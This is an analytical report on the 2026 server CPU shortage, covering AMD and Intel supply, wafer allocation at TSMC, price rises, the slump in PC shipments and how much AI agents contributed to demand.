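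Ramsay also said that when TSMC is deciding whether to add capacity, it investigates "two or three levels deep in the customer base" to find out where the demand comes from. For example, a cloud company that needs 10,000 processors might ask both AMD and an Arm chip designer for 10,000, intending to buy from whichever delivers first. TSMC would receive requests for 20,000 and could discover the duplication by asking the cloud company. It would be less likely to discover a duplicate order at Intel, which makes most of its own chips. Ramsay had an incentive to praise TSMC, because AMD wanted more wafers from it. But if TSMC does make these checks, AMD's orders there are a better guide to real demand than the queues at distributors.

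AMD also has to pay for much of this production before it can sell the chips. Its inventory grew from $7.9 billion at the end of 2025 to $11.5 billion by late September 2026, mainly because it was preparing for data-center sales, according to Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). The total includes unfinished wafers and GPUs, so the increase doesn't mean that AMD had spare EPYC chips.

### Competition for 3-nanometer wafers

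Ramsay named TSMC's 3-nanometer process as one place where supply was tight. AMD uses it for the Turin (fifth-generation EPYC) server CPUs with the most cores and for its MI350 GPUs, and Nvidia uses it for its Rubin GPUs. TSMC can make any of these chips on the same type of line, so each wafer it starts for a GPU is one it cannot use for a server CPU.

AMD therefore also has to divide its own allotment. In May its finance chief, Jean Hu, said that server CPUs were raising AMD's gross margin and that its next GPUs, the MI450 series, would have a lower margin than the company's average. That gives AMD a reason to favor its EPYC server CPUs when wafers are scarce. But AMD had promised GPUs to OpenAI and Meta, and Hu said in June that both customers' forecasts for 2027 were above AMD's original plan. AMD doesn't publish how it divides its wafers, so outsiders can't calculate how many more EPYC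 chips it could have made if it had made fewer GPUs.

CPUs and GPUs compete less for packaging capacity. A large AI GPU sits beside stacks of fast memory on a layer of silicon, and making that package requires specialized equipment. Turin's chiplets connect through wiring in the substrate instead. A shortage of that equipment would limit GPU production without directly delaying Turin, but both need substrates, which were also scarce. In May, Su said AMD was seeking much more packaging and testing capacity as well as more wafers.

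AMD could also add supply on older nodes, so it was short mainly of the chips that customers most wanted. Su said it was shipping "a lot of Genoas", the fourth-generation EPYC chips, whose cores TSMC makes on a 5-nanometer process. Sales of the still older Milan were falling, even though TSMC makes its cores on yet another node. Su explained that customers prefer newer processors because they do the same work with less power and at a lower running cost. Milan also needs older memory and motherboards, so a customer building a new data center could not easily substitute it for Turin.

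### AMD's results in 2026

AMD does not publish server CPU revenue in dollars. Its first-quarter results, released in May (AMD, 2026), and its second-quarter results (AMD, 2026) give only data-center revenue, which includes GPUs. The growth rates for server CPUs come from executives' remarks on earnings calls. The table lists the two measures separately, along with Intel's data-center growth from the previous section. All growth rates are relative to the same quarter of 2025.

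| Quarter of 2026 | AMD data-center revenue | AMD data-center growth | AMD server CPU growth | Intel data-center growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.8 billion | 57% | more than 50% | 22% |
| Second | $6.7 billion | 107% | more than 70% (forecast) | 59% |
| Third | $8.5 billion | 97% | more than 100% | 78% |

AMD's data-center revenue grew 107% in the second quarter, considerably more than demand for its CPUs, and AMD had forecast much slower growth for server CPUs. Data-center revenue also includes GPUs, and GPU sales had been unusually weak a year earlier, when American export controls stopped AMD from selling its MI308 GPU in China and it took an $800 million charge, mostly for unsold stock.

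Kovar reports that, according to Su, third-quarter server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses each more than doubled, however, compared with a forecast of more than 80% growth. Total data-center revenue rose 97%, so the rest of it, mostly GPUs, must have grown more slowly than server CPUs.

AMD gave that forecast in August. Wafers it ordered afterwards could not have become processors by the end of September, so they cannot explain the extra sales. AMD may have made a cautious forecast, sold more of its expensive models or finished some chips earlier than planned.

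AMD's server CPU revenue in the third quarter was probably at least $4.3 billion. *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (Blackwood, 2026) gives revenue of $8.5 billion for AMD's data-center division. Eastmoney reports that AMD expected its data-center AI business, which sells GPUs, to overtake server CPUs in revenue in the fourth quarter. If it had not already done so by the third quarter, CPUs brought in about half or more of the division's revenue.

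### How much of the growth came from extra chips

In June, Hu said that about two thirds of AMD's server CPU growth in the first quarter, and of the growth it forecast for the second, came from selling more units. Revenue is the number of chips multiplied by their average price, so the two kinds of growth combine as follows:

1 + revenue growth = (1 + unit growth) × (1 + price growth)

If AMD's revenue grew by 50% and two thirds of that growth came from selling more chips, it sold about 33% more chips and the average price rose by 12.5% (1.5 / 1.333 − 1). For example, a company that sold 300 processors at $1,000 each one year and 400 at $1,125 the next would increase its revenue from $300,000 to $450,000.

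| Revenue growth | Unit growth | Growth in average price |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 47% | 16% |

Hu did not explain how she divided the growth. Another reasonable method splits it in proportion to logarithms, which for 50% revenue growth gives 31% more units and a 14% higher price. By either method, AMD was shipping roughly a third more server processors than a year earlier in the same months that customers were reporting long waits. The shortage came from demand rising even faster than AMD's output.

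The 12.5% increase in the average price may partly reflect a shift to newer chips. Hu said that newer generations have more cores, which raises the average even if no individual price changes. Turin, the newest generation then on sale, rose to more than half of AMD's server CPU revenue in the first quarter. Su acknowledged that AMD had also raised prices to share higher costs with customers. Neither executive said how much each effect contributed.

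### What the Venice generation changes

Venice, the sixth generation of EPYC, uses TSMC's 2-nanometer process and has up to 256 cores, compared with 192 in the largest Turin. AMD launched it in July and began commercial shipments in the third quarter. Su said server makers had committed to more than 240 Venice designs, 20% more than for Turin. Cloud companies were installing the chips in the fourth quarter, before offering them to customers in early 2027.

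The new node gives AMD a second source of its most advanced server chips. TSMC makes the cores for Venice and for the largest versions of Turin on different nodes, and AMD plans to keep selling both, so Venice adds to AMD's total supply instead of replacing Turin. Venice also helps by fitting more cores on each chip. A customer that needs a million cores could buy about 3,900 of the largest Venices instead of 5,200 of the largest Turins. That is 25% fewer processors and packages, though each one would be larger and more expensive.

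This doesn't end the shortage, however. AMD also uses the 2-nanometer process in its MI450 GPUs, so its CPUs and GPUs compete for wafers on the new node as well. Production of Venice was still at an early stage in November. Ramsay described it as the "primary workhorse for next year", so it should relieve the shortage mainly in 2027.

Customers also need memory for the new chips. The CPU-only version of AMD's Helion rack holds 144 Venice processors. Each Venice core can work on two streams of instructions, called threads, so the rack has 73,728 threads. Cloud companies often rent out one thread as one virtual CPU. If an operator gave each agent's sandbox two virtual CPUs, the rack could hold 36,864 sandboxes. Chang and colleagues found that a sandbox typically needed 0.8 gigabytes of memory at its peak, so those sandboxes could use about 29 terabytes if they all peaked at once. An operator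 that could get only half that much would have to leave many cores idle or plan for fewer sandboxes to peak at the same time.

AMD tries to prevent such mismatches by planning deliveries with customers, who mostly buy their own server memory. Su said in May that the aim was to pair every CPU or GPU with memory, so that AMD didn't ship processors that customers couldn't use. Because each processor needs memory, extra wafers from TSMC will not always produce extra working servers.

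### Which company added supply faster

According to Jon Peddie Research's third-quarter figures, AMD had 34.1% of 8.13 million x86 server CPUs, or about 2.77 million, and Intel had about 5.36 million. The table gives a rough estimate of how much each company had grown, assuming that AMD's revenue exactly doubled. It shows the result if two thirds of AMD's revenue growth came from selling more units, as in the first half of the year, and if only half did.

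| Share of AMD's growth from units | Growth in AMD's units | Growth in Intel's units | AMD's share of the additional processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 67% | 9% | 72% |
| Half | 50% | 13% | 60% |

In either case, AMD supplied most of the additional processors even though it sold only about half as many as Intel. These are estimates, because Jon Peddie Research and AMD may count server chips differently. But the difference in growth is large and fits what the companies reported about prices. AMD's growth in the first half came mostly from selling more chips, while most of Intel's record third-quarter growth came from higher revenue per chip.

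Intel had its own factories, but the benefit was limited because it had stopped expanding its older lines and was still improving yields on Intel 3. AMD had asked TSMC early for more supply, and TSMC was able to provide much of it. Ramsay thought AMD could also get "maybe more than our fair share" of TSMC's additional capacity. AMD couldn't promise investors much based on its relationship with TSMC, since Nvidia and others wanted the same wafers, but Su said in May that AMD was getting more supply as customers asked for more.

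AMD could also move some chips from PCs to servers faster than Intel could. Its desktop Ryzen 9000 processors and the versions of Turin with larger cores use the same type of chiplet. AMD can therefore decide which product a finished chiplet goes into at the packaging stage, weeks before delivery, whereas Intel has to choose when it starts the wafer. When an analyst suggested in May that AMD was redirecting these chiplets to servers, Su discussed PC demand without confirming the shift. Redirecting them would not have increased the supply of the Turin models with the most cores, which use a different chiplet.

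AMD's share of x86 server CPU units rose during the shortage, from a little over 33% in the first quarter to 35.5% in the third, according to Mercury Research. Its share of revenue was about 46% in the first quarter, and Su said it gained more in the third. AMD wants more than half. While both companies are short of chips, these shares partly depend on which of them can deliver. A cloud company that wanted Xeons but bought EPYC chips to avoid a wait counts as a gain for AMD, but it could return to Intel once supply improves, since both chips run x86 programs.

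AMD expected total revenue of about $17 billion in the fourth quarter, compared with Intel's forecast of $15 billion to $16 billion. *AMD earnings* (Dina, 2026) reports that this would be the first quarter in which AMD's revenue exceeded Intel's. The comparison is a poor measure of server CPU sales, because AMD's total includes its fast-growing GPU sales.

AMD expected server CPU revenue to about double in 2027, compared with the growth of more than 70% it had forecast three months earlier. Su attributed the higher forecast to both larger orders and additional supply, according to Eastmoney's translation of the November call. If two thirds of the growth again came from units, AMD would need about 67% more processors than in 2026. When an analyst asked whether demand would exceed supply if AMD could get more components, Su said AMD was working with suppliers to obtain more wafers, substrates,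 packaging and memory, but she did not say how many orders it could not fill.

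## Rationing, prices and the effect on PC and server makers

Intel and AMD both shipped more server processors in 2026 than in 2025, but orders grew faster than shipments. This created a backlog, and some customers waited much longer than others.

### How a shortage becomes a queue

Suppose customers order 100 processors a year and suppliers ship 100. Orders then rise to 115 a year, while shipments rise only to 105. After a year, customers are still waiting for 10 processors. A new order will take

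wait in weeks = backlog ÷ yearly shipments × 52

which here is 10 ÷ 105 × 52, or about five weeks. A 12-week wait would require a backlog of about 24 processors.

In March, PC and server makers were reporting waits of eight to 12 weeks, only about two months after Intel said its spare stock had run out. A gap of 10 processors a year can't explain that. The real gap may have been larger, since neither company publishes its unfilled orders. But the queue can also lengthen without any increase in the number of processors that customers need, as these variations on the example show:

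| Change to the example | Backlog | Yearly shipments | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 105 | 5 weeks |
| Buyers order four weeks early, or add four weeks of stock | 19 | 105 | 9 weeks |
| Every waiting buyer places the same order twice | 20 | 105 | 10 weeks |
| The whole shortage falls on models that make up 32 of the 105 shipped | 10 | 32 | 16 weeks |

The evidence best supports a shortage concentrated in certain models. The six-month waits in China were for two older generations of Xeon, and AsiaOne's *Intel, AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese clients* (2026), a Reuters story from July, repeats that they applied only to "some products". In the same month, the Minnesota server builder Nor-Tech was waiting six to eight weeks. Intel's supply chain chief, Dave Guzzi, had said in the spring that processors were short "across the board", according to heise online. His statement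 is consistent with the uneven waits if all Intel processor families were in short supply, but some much more so than others.

There is also good evidence of early buying, particularly of PCs. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) reports that PC makers and distributors stocked up in the first half of the year to get ahead of price rises. The evidence for early buying of server CPUs comes from a single distributor in China.

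Intel's statement that its spare stock was gone is harder to assess, because its accounts still showed plenty of finished chips. Running out of stock doesn't itself add to the backlog, but buyers lengthen it if they then try to rebuild their own reserves. Double ordering is common in shortages, although nobody has documented it on a large scale in this one. AMD's account of how carefully TSMC checks for it suggests that TSMC considers it a real risk.

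### Who gets processors first

Intel and AMD had more orders than they could fill. They raised prices until some buyers gave up, and they also chose which customers to supply.

Intel and AMD put server chips ahead of PC chips, mainly because server chips earn more per wafer. Among PC chips, they favored the expensive ones. In March, heise online expected entry-level and mid-range processors to become the scarcest because of their low profit margins. Six months later, supply-chain sources told DigiTimes that Intel was still giving server chips priority in its own factories. TechSpot's *Intel's CPUs could get 10% more expensive next month* (2026) says Intel might also stop making some of its less profitable processors with few cores. That would most affect makers of industrial PCs and embedded systems, such as the computers inside factory machines, because their customers often need the same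 chip for many years.

Among server customers, the largest cloud companies have the most influence. The systems integrator executive whom Martin interviewed described a hyperscaler's approach as "I'll take everything you have, what else you got?" That executive's corporate customers were not short of processors, so a small business could apparently do fairly well by buying complete servers from a large manufacturer such as Dell. Nor-Tech, by contrast, builds its own machines and had to wait.

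Some buyers also reserved supply in advance, which lengthened the wait for everyone else. In the example above, if buyers with long-term supply agreements order 80 of the 115 processors each year and receive all of them, the remaining buyers order 35 and receive 25. The backlog after a year is still 10, but it consists entirely of the remaining buyers' orders, so their wait is about 21 weeks. That is close to the longest waits that customers reported in 2026, even though total shipments in the example are only 9% below orders. The figure of 80 is invented, because neither Intel nor AMD has said how much of its output it has promised to particular customers.

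### The supply agreements

In March, Zinsner said only that customers were looking at long-term agreements. In April, Tan reported that Intel had signed several during the first quarter, including a multi-year deal with Google.

By July, Intel and AMD were also signing longer purchase commitments with Chinese server customers, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Neither company responded to Reuters, but Tan's remarks in April make the report credible. *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026) describes Chinese cloud and internet companies as being "pushed" into such commitments.

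The Chinese agreements typically fix the number of processors a customer will buy but not the price, and most last about a year. One of the two people said Intel and AMD had also discussed commitments of two years or more with some customers.

Suppose processors cost $5,000 each and a cloud company agrees to buy 12,000 over a year, expecting to spend $60 million. If the price rises by 20% halfway through, the second 6,000 processors cost $6,000 each and the total comes to $66 million. The company has a place in the queue but no protection from price rises caused by scarcity. Customers would accept those terms only if they expected processors to remain scarce and worried more about going without than about overpaying.

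The agreements are therefore better evidence of real demand than a long queue, but they do not prove how many processors the buyers will use, because a company afraid of running short may commit to more than it needs. A one-year agreement also does little to justify a new factory, which takes several years to build. The multi-year deals are more useful to Intel for this, because Tan refused to build new lines without committed customers.

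### Price rises after March

Intel had already raised its PC chip prices by around 10% early in the year, according to *A third round of Intel CPU price hikes* (Murtaza, 2026). AMD was due to follow in April. More increases came in the summer. The table lists the largest reported increases and the price each report used for comparison.

| When (2026) | Processors | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
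| July | Intel Core Ultra 7 270K Plus, for desktops | from $299 to between $339 and $349 (13% to 17%) |
| July | Intel Core Ultra 5 250K Plus, for desktops | from $199 to between $219 and $229 (10% to 15%) |
| July | Some fifth-generation Xeons | up to $1,300 or more above the launch price |
| July | Some Xeon 6 models | about double the price in mid-2025 |
| January to July | Some server CPUs in China | more than 40% |
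| October | Intel CPUs, models not specified | about 10%, reported in advance but not confirmed |

The desktop prices come from TechSpot, and the Xeon prices come from *英特尔确认，CPU涨价！* (杨, 2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper. Intel told the newspaper that it had adjusted prices because of changing market conditions and its supply chain costs. *Intel confirms price hikes on select consumer and server CPUs* (Shilov, 2026) also reports Intel's confirmation and puts the increase for some Xeons at more than $1,000.

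Intel doubled the recommended prices of some Xeon 6 chips, but they still cost less than at their launch in 2024 because Intel had cut their prices in 2025. It had in effect withdrawn a discount that it no longer needed to offer. The fifth-generation Xeons are a clearer sign of scarcity, because older processors normally become cheaper, but some of these cost more in July 2026 than when they were new.

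An extra $1,300 per processor would add $1.3 million to the bill of a company buying 500 servers with two such Xeons each. But the largest buyers negotiate their own prices, so changes in the recommended price may not affect them much.

One of the two people who spoke to Reuters gave the figure of more than 40% for China and said that some prices were still rising by more than 10% a month. An increase of 40% over six months averages about 6% a month, so either the increases were speeding up or the two figures describe different products.

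Intel's average price per server chip is a better guide to what customers paid overall, because it includes negotiated prices. Zafar (2026), in *Intel Bets on Premium Chips, and the Gamble Pays Off*, reports that this average rose 48% in the second quarter while the number of chips sold rose 9%. Together, these increases imply revenue growth of about 61% (1.48 × 1.09 = 1.61), close to the 59% year-over-year growth Intel reported for its data-center division.

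Much of the 48% came from customers choosing more expensive models. If Intel sells one $4,000 chip and one $8,000 chip one year, then two $8,000 chips the next, its average price rises by a third although neither chip's price has changed. Still, little of Intel's growth in the second quarter came from selling more processors. AMD's average price rose by only about 16% in the same quarter, if the proportions its finance chief gave are right.

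### What happened to PC makers in the spring

In March, PC makers including HP and Dell were receiving fewer processors than they needed, and Nikkei's sources expected the second quarter to be worse. Intel had promised that supply would improve.

Overall, Intel was right. Shipments of PC and server processors usually fall slightly in the second quarter, but in 2026 they grew more than 10% from the first quarter, according to Mercury Research. Tom's Hardware's *Desktop CPU shipments crater 20% amid high component costs* quotes the firm's principal analyst, Dean McCarron, who attributed the growth to a large increase in Intel's supply, especially of laptop chips.

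Shipments of desktop CPUs fell by 20%, so the gaming PC executive who had been preparing for far fewer chips may also have been right. Intel's choices about what to make could explain part of that fall, but desktop buyers also faced very high prices for other components. Many buy memory separately at retail prices, while a large laptop maker can negotiate with its suppliers.

The shortage also helped Intel's competitors in laptops. AMD's share of x86 laptop processors rose to 28.9% in the second quarter, from 20.6% a year earlier, even though Intel supplied extra chips. In March, heise online reported that laptop makers were more willing to consider Qualcomm's Arm-based Snapdragon processors if Qualcomm could deliver more than Intel and AMD.

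Intel responded by moving PC makers from its older chips to its newest ones. That freed capacity for Xeons but was less convenient for the PC makers. A new generation of laptop processor usually needs a new motherboard, so a manufacturer cannot simply put it into last year's cheap model.

### The fall in PC shipments

In the third quarter of 2026, PC makers shipped about a fifth fewer computers than a year earlier. Four research firms published estimates, and they differ on the number of PCs more than on the size of the fall:

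| Research firm | PCs shipped, third quarter of 2026 | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner | 55.4 million | −22.4% |
| Counterpoint | 57 million | −21% |
| Omdia | 58.1 million | −21.2% |
| IDC | 62.7 million | −20.1% |

Telecompaper's *Global PC shipments slump 21% in Q3* (2026) reports Omdia figures showing that desktop shipments fell by 23.5% and laptop shipments by 20.6%. The declines were similar, so by then the slump was no longer mainly a desktop problem.

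Some of the fall resulted from the earlier rush to buy. According to IDC, shipments in the second quarter were only 3.8% lower than a year before because distributors were filling their warehouses, and they had to sell those PCs in the third quarter. Adding the two quarters together removes some of this distortion. IDC's percentages imply shipments of about 132 million PCs over the six months, down 12% from about 150 million in the same months of 2025, compared with a fall of 20% in the third quarter alone. IDC forecasts a similar fall of 11.3% for the whole of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Global PC Shipments Fall 21% as Lenovo Keeps Its Q3 Market Lead* (2026).

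However, *Global PC Shipments Plunge 21% in Q3 2026* (Kang, 2026) gives Counterpoint's forecast that shipments would fall by 27% in the fourth quarter. If early buying were the main cause, shipments should have started to recover once distributors had sold their extra stock, so at least some of the lost sales were due to people and businesses deciding not to buy.

Every large manufacturer shipped fewer PCs, but by very different amounts. Gibson (2026), in *PC shipments fall to Q1 2023 levels*, lists Gartner's estimates:

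| Manufacturer | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|
| HP | −30.9% |
| Dell | −25.4% |
| Lenovo | −22.4% |
| Asus | −13.0% |
| Acer | −11.2% |
| Apple | −7.1% |
| All others | −25.6% |

By the autumn, what customers could afford seems to have mattered more than which manufacturers could get chips. HP and Dell did much worse than Asus and Acer, which are smaller. If access to processors had decided sales, the biggest buyers should have lost the least. Gartner says HP did badly because it sells many of its PCs to price-sensitive consumers and ordinary businesses. The smallest manufacturers lost more than the market as a whole, but about as much as Dell.

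### Memory prices and processor prices

PCs became more expensive mainly because of memory. Gartner estimates that the cost of DRAM, the working memory in a computer, rose fivefold in the year to the second quarter. Reported price increases for PC processors were mostly between 10% and 17%.

The effect on a particular PC depends on how much of each component it contains, but the difference is too large for that to change the answer. If memory that used to cost M now costs 5M, it adds 4M to the price of the parts. A 15% increase on a processor that used to cost C adds 0.15C. The two are equal only when

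0.15C = 4M, or C ≈ 27M

so the processor would have to have cost 27 times as much as the memory. For example, if a laptop had $40 of memory and a $150 processor, the memory would add $160 to its cost and the processor $22.50. A manufacturer with a long-term memory contract would have paid less than the market price, but even if its memory costs had only doubled, the memory in this laptop would have added $40, nearly twice as much as the processor.

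Apple is a useful comparison because it designs the processors in its Macs instead of buying them from Intel or AMD. According to 杨's article, it still raised the prices of MacBooks, iPads and other products by around 20% worldwide in late June, and blamed the cost of memory and storage chips. Memory and storage costs alone can therefore explain a large increase. Apple's shipments fell much less than its competitors'. Not depending on x86 processors may have helped, but Gartner credits Apple's range of mainstream MacBooks, and the shipment figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

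Intel and AMD also blame memory for the slump, but it suits both companies to blame a product they don't sell. Gartner and IDC are more independent, and neither attributes the slump to memory prices alone. Gartner also points to manufacturers using scarce components in their more expensive PCs, which left fewer cheap ones on sale. The processor shortage probably hurt PC sales mainly in this way. A 15% increase on a $100 processor would not stop many people from buying a laptop. But if the manufacturer can't get the $100 processor at all, it has to use a $200 one or sell nothing. Customers who would have bought the cheap laptop then face a much larger price increase than any chipmaker announced.

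### How PC chips became plentiful while Xeons stayed scarce

AI contributed to both the PC slump and the shortage of server CPUs. Companies building AI data centers bought huge amounts of memory, which made PCs more expensive, and they also competed for server processors. They were willing to pay more for both. Households with a working laptop could wait another year to replace it.

Once PC sales weakened, orders for PC processors could fall much faster than sales, because manufacturers also wanted to hold fewer chips. For example, a manufacturer that sells 100,000 laptops a month might keep two months' worth of processors, or 200,000, in stock. If sales fall 20%, to 80,000 a month, it will want to keep only 160,000. It can then build 40,000 of the next month's laptops from excess stock, so it needs to buy only 40,000 processors, 60% fewer than the 100,000 it used to buy each month.

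Tan described this process in October, saying that customers had begun to warn of a slowdown in recent weeks and that PC makers were "aggressively managing inventory" because their computers were selling more slowly. AMD was also limiting its shipments to match its customers' sales, according to Kovar. PC makers had complained of a processor shortage in the spring, but by the autumn most were trying to avoid excess stock. A few chips remained hard to get, such as Intel's cheap Wildcat Lake.

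In the third quarter, PC chip shipments fell while server chip shipments grew. Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025* reports that total x86 processor shipments fell to 68.93 million, down from both the previous quarter and a year earlier, while server CPU shipments rose by 20% over the year. Server chips made up only about 12% of the total, so their growth could not offset the sharp fall in PC chips. Intel regained some overall market share, mostly because of desktop processors, which suggests that it was no longer short of the PC chips customers wanted.

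Weak PC demand helps server customers only a little and slowly, because Intel can switch just some of its PC production to Xeons and the extra processors take about half a year to arrive. Weak demand also does little to relieve the shortage of the large substrates that the newest Xeons need.

### What Intel and AMD expect in 2027

Intel expected its PC sales to fall by 20% in the fourth quarter, from $8.1 billion in the third. That drop of about $1.6 billion would be more than five times the roughly $300 million that Intel expected the explosion in Israel to cost it in the same quarter. Intel's shares fell 20% in evening trading on the day it published the forecast, according to EconoTimes' *CNBC Reports 20% Intel Share Drop After Results; Company Flags PC Slowdown* (2026), although its data-center division had just reported 78% growth.

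Intel expected the PC slowdown to last through at least the first half of 2027. Tan said it would continue until memory became easier to get and prices started to return to normal. AMD was planning for PC shipments across the industry to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027, but expected its own PC business to do better. Su thought consumers would be more sensitive than businesses to higher prices.

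These forecasts roughly match IDC's. In July 陈舒歆, a senior manager at IDC China, thought the Chinese PC market would need five or six quarters to recover, until late 2027. In October IDC said that overstocked distributors might offer discounts in the short term, but that prices would stay well above those of a year earlier. It also warned that a weaker economy could worsen the outlook.

Neither company expected a similar fall in server demand. Tan said Intel would have trouble keeping up with demand in future quarters, and AMD expected its server CPU revenue to about double in 2027. The PC slump lets Intel make somewhat more server chips, but only while memory stays expensive. If memory prices fall in the second half of 2027 and people replace the laptops they have been keeping, PC makers will want more processors again, and Intel will have to divide its wafers between them and its server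 customers, as it did in early 2026.

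## How much of the shortage AI agents explain

Server orders kept growing in the autumn of 2026 while PC sales fell, so the cause of the shortage must affect servers far more than PCs. Intel and AMD both cite AI agents, and the evidence partly supports that explanation. AI of all kinds probably accounts for most of the demand that chipmakers failed to foresee. Agents were probably a minor part of that demand when the shortage began in 2025 and a much larger part by late 2026.

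Even perfect data wouldn't give a single percentage for how much of the shortage agents explain. In the earlier example of a queue, orders rose from 100 processors a year to 115 while shipments rose to 105, which left 10 orders unfilled. Suppose nine of the 15 extra orders came from agents and six from the replacement of old servers. Without agents, only one order would have gone unfilled, so agents would explain 90% of the shortage. By the same method, replacements would explain 60%, since four orders would have gone unfilled without them, and the two shares add up to 150%. More useful questions are how many of the extra orders came from agents and whether there would have been a shortage without them.

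### The case for agents

At first glance, the timing seems consistent with agents causing the shortage. AMD's Jean Hu said in June that businesses began adopting agents between January and March 2026, while revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI was rising quickly. Waits for processors reached several months in the same period. Server shipments also grew 4% from the previous quarter, more than DIGITIMES had expected. In *Global server market, 1Q 2026*, DIGITIMES analyst Hsiao attributes the growth to tools such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, and reports that cloud companies shifted their purchases toward general-purpose servers, as they would if they needed CPUs to run agents' tools.

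Large customers also changed their plans abruptly. According to CRN Asia's *Intel expects CPU shortage to peak before April*, Zinsner said that in mid-2025 every hyperscaler Intel talked to expected to need more cores but not more chips. Their demand for chips then rose rapidly in the second half of the year. A new use for AI could explain this sudden change better than a need to replace old servers, which large buyers should have expected because they know how old their servers are.

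Analysts raised their forecasts too. In October 2025, DIGITIMES expected growth in server shipments to slow in 2026. In May, Hsiao's *Global server market and shipments, 2026* forecast growth of 19.2% and again credited agents. Later forecasts from IDC's *Servers Market Insights* and from Taiwan's Market Intelligence and Consulting Institute (MIC) (reported in Taipei Times, 2026) were lower.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Growth in server shipments in 2026 |
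|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES | October 2025 | slower than in 2025 |
| TrendForce | January 2026 | 12.8% |
| Hsiao | May 2026 | 19.2% |
| MIC | September 2026 | 15.1% |
| IDC | after the second quarter | about 12% |

IDC also raised its forecast for servers without accelerators because of agents and inference. But the forecasts range from 12% to 19%, and that seven-point difference may be as large as the entire increase from agents.

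AMD's growth came mostly from selling more chips, which could mean that customers had more work for CPUs or that they were buying early. Intel's growth gives less support to the first explanation, because most of it came from higher revenue per chip.

### Problems with the case

Most of this testimony comes from companies that sell CPUs and benefit when investors expect agents to keep demand high. Some of their claims are hard to reconcile with other evidence. According to 虎嗅网's *云端Agent兴起或将催生Agentic CPU新品类* (2026), Tan said Intel could supply only half of its customers. If he meant half of the processors they ordered, the backlog would have lengthened the wait to 13 weeks after three months and to a year after 12 months. But in July the server builder Nor-Tech was waiting only six to eight weeks. Tan may have been describing particular customers or models, or some of the orders may have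 been duplicates.

Hu called agent adoption "very early" in June, although she also called its pace "tremendous". Adoption that is still small, even if it is growing fast, can't account for most of the processors AMD had already sold. *Business development in the agentic AI era puts CPUs first* (Anthony, 2026) reports that in November Scott Tease, an AMD vice president, was still using the future tense, saying agentic AI "is going to be very CPU heavy".

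Independent analysts provide only a partial check on CPU sellers' claims, because they sometimes repeat the sellers' figures. For example, TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance* cites an estimate from Arm, which sells a server CPU, that AI data centers will need 120 million CPU cores per gigawatt to run agents, up from 30 million.

A more serious problem is that the hyperscalers increased their orders in the second half of 2025, before the wave of adoption that Hu described. TrendForce also dates the growth in server CPU demand to the same period, according to 钛媒体's *Agent改写算力账本，CPU不再是AI服务器的配角？* CRN Asia's *Intel warns of CPU shortage as it reports ‘improved execution’* reports that Intel could not fully meet demand for either server or PC chips in the third quarter of 2025.

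Many agents also weren't using data-center CPUs for their tools. 虎嗅网 describes Claude Code and Codex, the leading agents of the previous year, as running on users' own machines. When such an agent runs a shop's tests, they run on the programmer's laptop, and the data center needs CPUs only for the head nodes and any online services the agent calls. In July 2026, Anthropic made the cloud the default for its Cowork agent, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, which gives each user a workspace in the cloud. In September, Anthropic rebuilt Claude Code Projects to start a cloud virtual machine for each subtask. These products could greatly increase demand for server CPUs, but they arrived months after the long waits began.

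The gap in dates doesn't rule out agents as a cause of the shortage, because they could have raised CPU orders in 2025 even if few customers were using them yet. Cloud companies order servers for the growth they expect, so some of the orders in late 2025 may have been for agents that had not yet launched. AI companies also use CPUs to train agents before releasing them. In *Can the CPU Market Meet Agentic AI Demand?*, Burke (2026) blames the shortage partly on reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. If the task is to fix a program, a CPU has to test every attempt.

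### Replacing old servers

In January, Zinsner named the replacement of old servers as a cause, alongside AI. Early in 2024, DIGITIMES had forecast that growth in server shipments would slow in 2026 and then recover to 7.8% in 2027, as companies replaced machines bought during the pandemic. The surge came more than a year earlier than forecast and was about twice as large.

Companies replacing old processors also need fewer chips than they retire. A company that retires 1,000 processors with 64 cores each can get the same number of cores from about 333 of the largest Turins. This is consistent with the hyperscalers telling Intel in mid-2025 that they expected to need more cores but not more chips. Ordinary replacement can therefore explain why customers chose larger, more expensive processors, but not why they suddenly wanted so many more processors.

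However, AI may have caused some of the replacements. AMD's *Agentic AI Brings New Attention to CPUs in the AI Data Center* describes AI as "driving a global server refresh cycle". In January, TrendForce expected inference to support both replacement and expansion. For example, a cloud company that can't get more electricity might replace old servers early and use the power it saves for AI. Analysts could reasonably count the order for new servers as either replacement or AI demand.

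### Buying early to avoid higher memory prices

The Chinese distributor who spoke to Reuters said customers bought CPUs early to lock in cheaper memory. Early buying could have lengthened the queue quickly, but it can't keep orders above normal unless customers buy further and further ahead. Suppose customers normally order 300 processors a quarter, or 100 a month, and start ordering one month early. Orders rise to 400 in the first quarter, return to 300 in the next, and fall to 200 in the quarter when customers stop ordering early.

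PC shipments roughly followed this pattern, with distributors stocking up in the first half of 2026 and shipments falling by about a fifth in the third quarter. Server shipments did not follow it. They were 15.4% higher in the second quarter than a year earlier, according to IDC. DIGITIMES's *4Q26伺服器出貨續強 Vera Rubin供應受限、Arm架構CPU成主角* (2026) forecasts that they will rise 5.5% from the third quarter to the fourth, the fastest quarterly growth of the year.

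Early buying therefore probably explains part of the winter queue but little of the growth since then. Shipments could still fall later. Suppliers can keep them high for months by working through old orders, and IDC expects memory prices to keep rising through at least the second half of 2027, so customers still have a reason to buy early.

### Head nodes for GPU clusters

AI companies would have bought many GPUs in 2026 even if nobody used agents, and those GPUs need head nodes. In March Lenovo blamed its long waits on orders for GPU servers. Tease described another source of CPU demand unrelated to agents, saying customers had attached too many GPUs to each CPU and found the GPUs sitting idle.

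MIC's forecast for 2026 shows roughly how much of the growth came from AI servers. The table's 2025 figures are calculated from the forecast's growth rates.

| Type of server | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers | 3.8 million | 4.6 million | 0.8 million |
| All other servers | 10.6 million | 12.0 million | 1.4 million |
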